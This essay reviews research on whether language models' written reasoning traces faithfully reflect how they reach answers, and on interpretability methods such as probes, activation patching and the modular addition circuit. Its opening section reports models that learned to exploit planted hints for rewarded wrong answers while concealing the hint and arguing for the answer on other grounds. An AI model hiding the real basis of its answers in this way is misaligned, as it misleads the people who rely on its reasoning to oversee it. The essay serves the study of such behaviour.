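Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and others hid the answer in fake metadata. In cases where the researchers confirmed that a model had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

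Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they acknowledged using the hints in less than 2% of their traces. In many traces, they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is what increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

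A remark in a mathematician's prompt could therefore determine a model's approach without appearing in the trace. Helpful remarks may be especially easy to miss. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of this gap may arise because a model given a correct hint may also solve the puzzle independently and have nothing to acknowledge.

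Anthropic points out that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a reasoning trace. On harder problems, a model may have to write down what it relies on. The percentages also depend on how strictly the grader distinguishes relying on a hint from only mentioning it.

Traces can be unfaithful even when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than older models, but still did so sometimes.

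### Traces cut, corrupted and swapped

A trace may also contain text that has no effect on the answer. To find such text, experimenters edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments of this kind, in which models could still answer correctly after researchers cut their traces short or inserted errors.

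In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored individual reasoning steps. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because the earlier steps may already contain the same information. If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% with the earlier steps intact, and from 40% to 10% with them altered, the score is the average of the two changes, (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16.

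On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". In a test with another large model, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely changed accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

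"Decorative" may be too strong for some of these steps. Because the model has to answer right after the altered step, the score can miss steps that mainly affect what the model writes next, such as a decision to drop an approach. Those may be the most important steps in a research problem.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from correct traces of a standard search algorithm, which list each square as the algorithm considers it, so a program could check every step. Others learned from traces that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so the traces had nothing to do with the problem. The models trained on swapped traces found paths about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on kinds of maze that they hadn't trained on. Even the models trained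 on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path.

The models trained on swapped traces can't have found their paths by following the steps they wrote, so a trace can help a model without describing how the model reaches its answer. But these models had only half a billion parameters and learned a single task from scratch. A large model trained on millions of meaningful arguments may use its traces differently.

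### Researchers disagree about what traces are

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the maze experiments, told Quanta Magazine that traces are more like "mumblings" that jog the memory. He suspects that they help a model retrieve something close to the answer from its training, and that their meaning barely matters. *Position* (2025), a paper from his group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training traces may matter more than what they mean. This view fits a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots could replace a written trace.

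Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. He says of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and attributes earlier negative results from Apple to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that findings about small, open models may not apply to the newest ones.

I think the experiments refute the assumption that a trace has to be meaningful to be useful. They don't show that the trace behind a research proof is meaningless, and some evidence from looking inside the models suggests that traces are more accurate on harder problems.

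### Reading and changing activations

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The model's parameters stay the same after training, but its activations depend on the text it is processing. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as which answer the model will eventually give.

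In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before a second model could infer it from the written trace. The model kept writing out reasoning after its answer was in effect fixed. On difficult science questions that take several steps, the traces looked much more like real reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the easy questions but only 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. "Aha" moments and changes of direction appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift towards a different answer, which suggests that they are not just for show.

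These questions each had a few fixed answers for the probe to choose from. A proof has no fixed set of answers, so a similar probe would need to detect the key idea in whatever form the model represents it.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. For example, they run a model on "226 − 68 =" and on "21 + 17 =", then repeat the first run with one component's activations copied from the second. If the answer moves from 158 towards 38, that component matters to the calculation. Researchers can also shift activations in a chosen direction. Zhao and colleagues found a direction that made a model use a step it would otherwise have ignored, even when the step contained an error.

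### A network that adds by turning a circle

The clearest success of this approach is a tiny network that does addition modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it also got nearly all the others right.

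The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. Adding the angles gives 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the position of 13. Because a full turn ends where it began, adding the angles gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry such as

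cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 13, scores 1, the maximum. But on a single circle, 14 would be only 3.2° away and score 0.998, so a tiny error could lead to the wrong answer. The network therefore uses five circles, around which the numbers wrap 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, putting 13 and 14 much farther apart. If all five circles count equally, 13 scores a total of 5 and 14 about −2.

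Mathematicians call these five rates of rotation frequencies, and splitting a pattern into frequencies is called Fourier analysis. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The network's method had developed gradually during training, before the sudden jump in accuracy. The jump came while the network was discarding what it had memorised.

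### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to do it less elegantly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) focused on neurons, individual units whose activation can be high or low, in four such models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. About 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to give an answer in that range.

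Rules of this kind solve 226 − 68 only in combination. Suppose another rule boosts numbers ending in 8 and a third boosts numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets all three boosts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising the answers and following a general method. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, because the other rules still produced many right answers.

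The rules did not always produce the correct answer. Llama3-8B got some sums wrong because the rules boosted the right number too weakly. These models process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do. Models that process each digit separately may use another method.

A larger model seems to combine several methods as well. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, while others compute that its last digit is 5 and its last two digits are 95. Together they give 95. The mechanisms for the final digits are fairly general, so the model is using something closer to a method than to a list of memorised sums.

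### Internal signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these can show whether a model understands something. They take understanding to mean grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it.

| Level | Internal sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal pattern represents a thing, however people describe it. | Claude 3 Sonnet had a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to several languages and to pictures. |
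| State of the world | The model connects such patterns into facts and can keep them up to date. | A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept track of all 64 squares. |
| Principled | A compact mechanism replaces many memorised facts. | The modular addition network turned sums into rotations. |

Researchers confirmed the first two examples by changing the activations. When they made the bridge pattern ten times stronger than its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they altered the Othello model's internal record of the board, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

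Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel, and they don't conclude that models usually understand what they are doing. Other mechanisms can override a good one. Some models, for example, have a mechanism that correctly detects whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but others override it when the premises sound absurd.

Researchers may be able to separate a model's recall from its reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz report that Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's parameters that matter only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. If this worked for research mathematics, experimenters could reduce a model's recall without training a new model on older text.

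A serious objection to the highest level is that a compact mechanism may not be enough for understanding. The modular addition network can't explain its method, and it can't add modulo 114, because it has no way to take in a different modulus. Hills's standard requires both abilities, so the network understands very little by that standard. Beckmann and Queloz would reply that its understanding is "crystallized", meaning fixed once training ends. That seems a fair description of what the network has, but a pocket calculator also has a compact, fixed mechanism for addition, and few people would say it understands addition.

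A compact mechanism may not be necessary for understanding either. Chess masters rely on tens of thousands of patterns, and we still say they understand chess. Networks that learn the same task can also differ in how compact they are. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one simple type of network uses every available frequency for modular addition, which would be 56 for the modulus 113, while networks like Nanda's use only a few. It would be odd to say that the more compact network understands addition better if both always give the right answer.

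Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but point out that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. I find this more convincing as a reason to trust a mind than as a definition of understanding. Block held that intelligence depends partly on the inner process, but his argument doesn't require that process to be compact. Looking inside a model is useful for testing mainly because it can show where a method will fail before anyone has tried those cases.

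### How far this is from explaining a proof

These methods are nowhere near explaining how a model finds a research-level proof. Williamson says the field is "far from understanding what is taking place in a large transformer", the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers are still studying even the modular addition network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) is one of several attempts to explain why training produces the network's frequencies at all.

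Answering "226 − 68 =" takes a model one token, while a typical OpenAI result from October probably took millions. Nikankin and colleagues could explain most, but not all, of how a model produces that one token. The idea behind a proof like OpenAI's may develop over thousands of tokens, and nobody has yet identified the activations that correspond to a step such as letting the degree of a number field grow.

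A more realistic goal is to study one key idea in a competition problem. Researchers could train a probe to recognise the idea in an open model's activations, then check whether the idea appears there before the model writes it down. If suppressing the idea in the activations stopped the model from solving the problem but didn't affect its other mathematics, they would have good evidence that the solution depended on the idea. Outside researchers can't do this with the models that produced the October proofs, because OpenAI doesn't publish their parameters.
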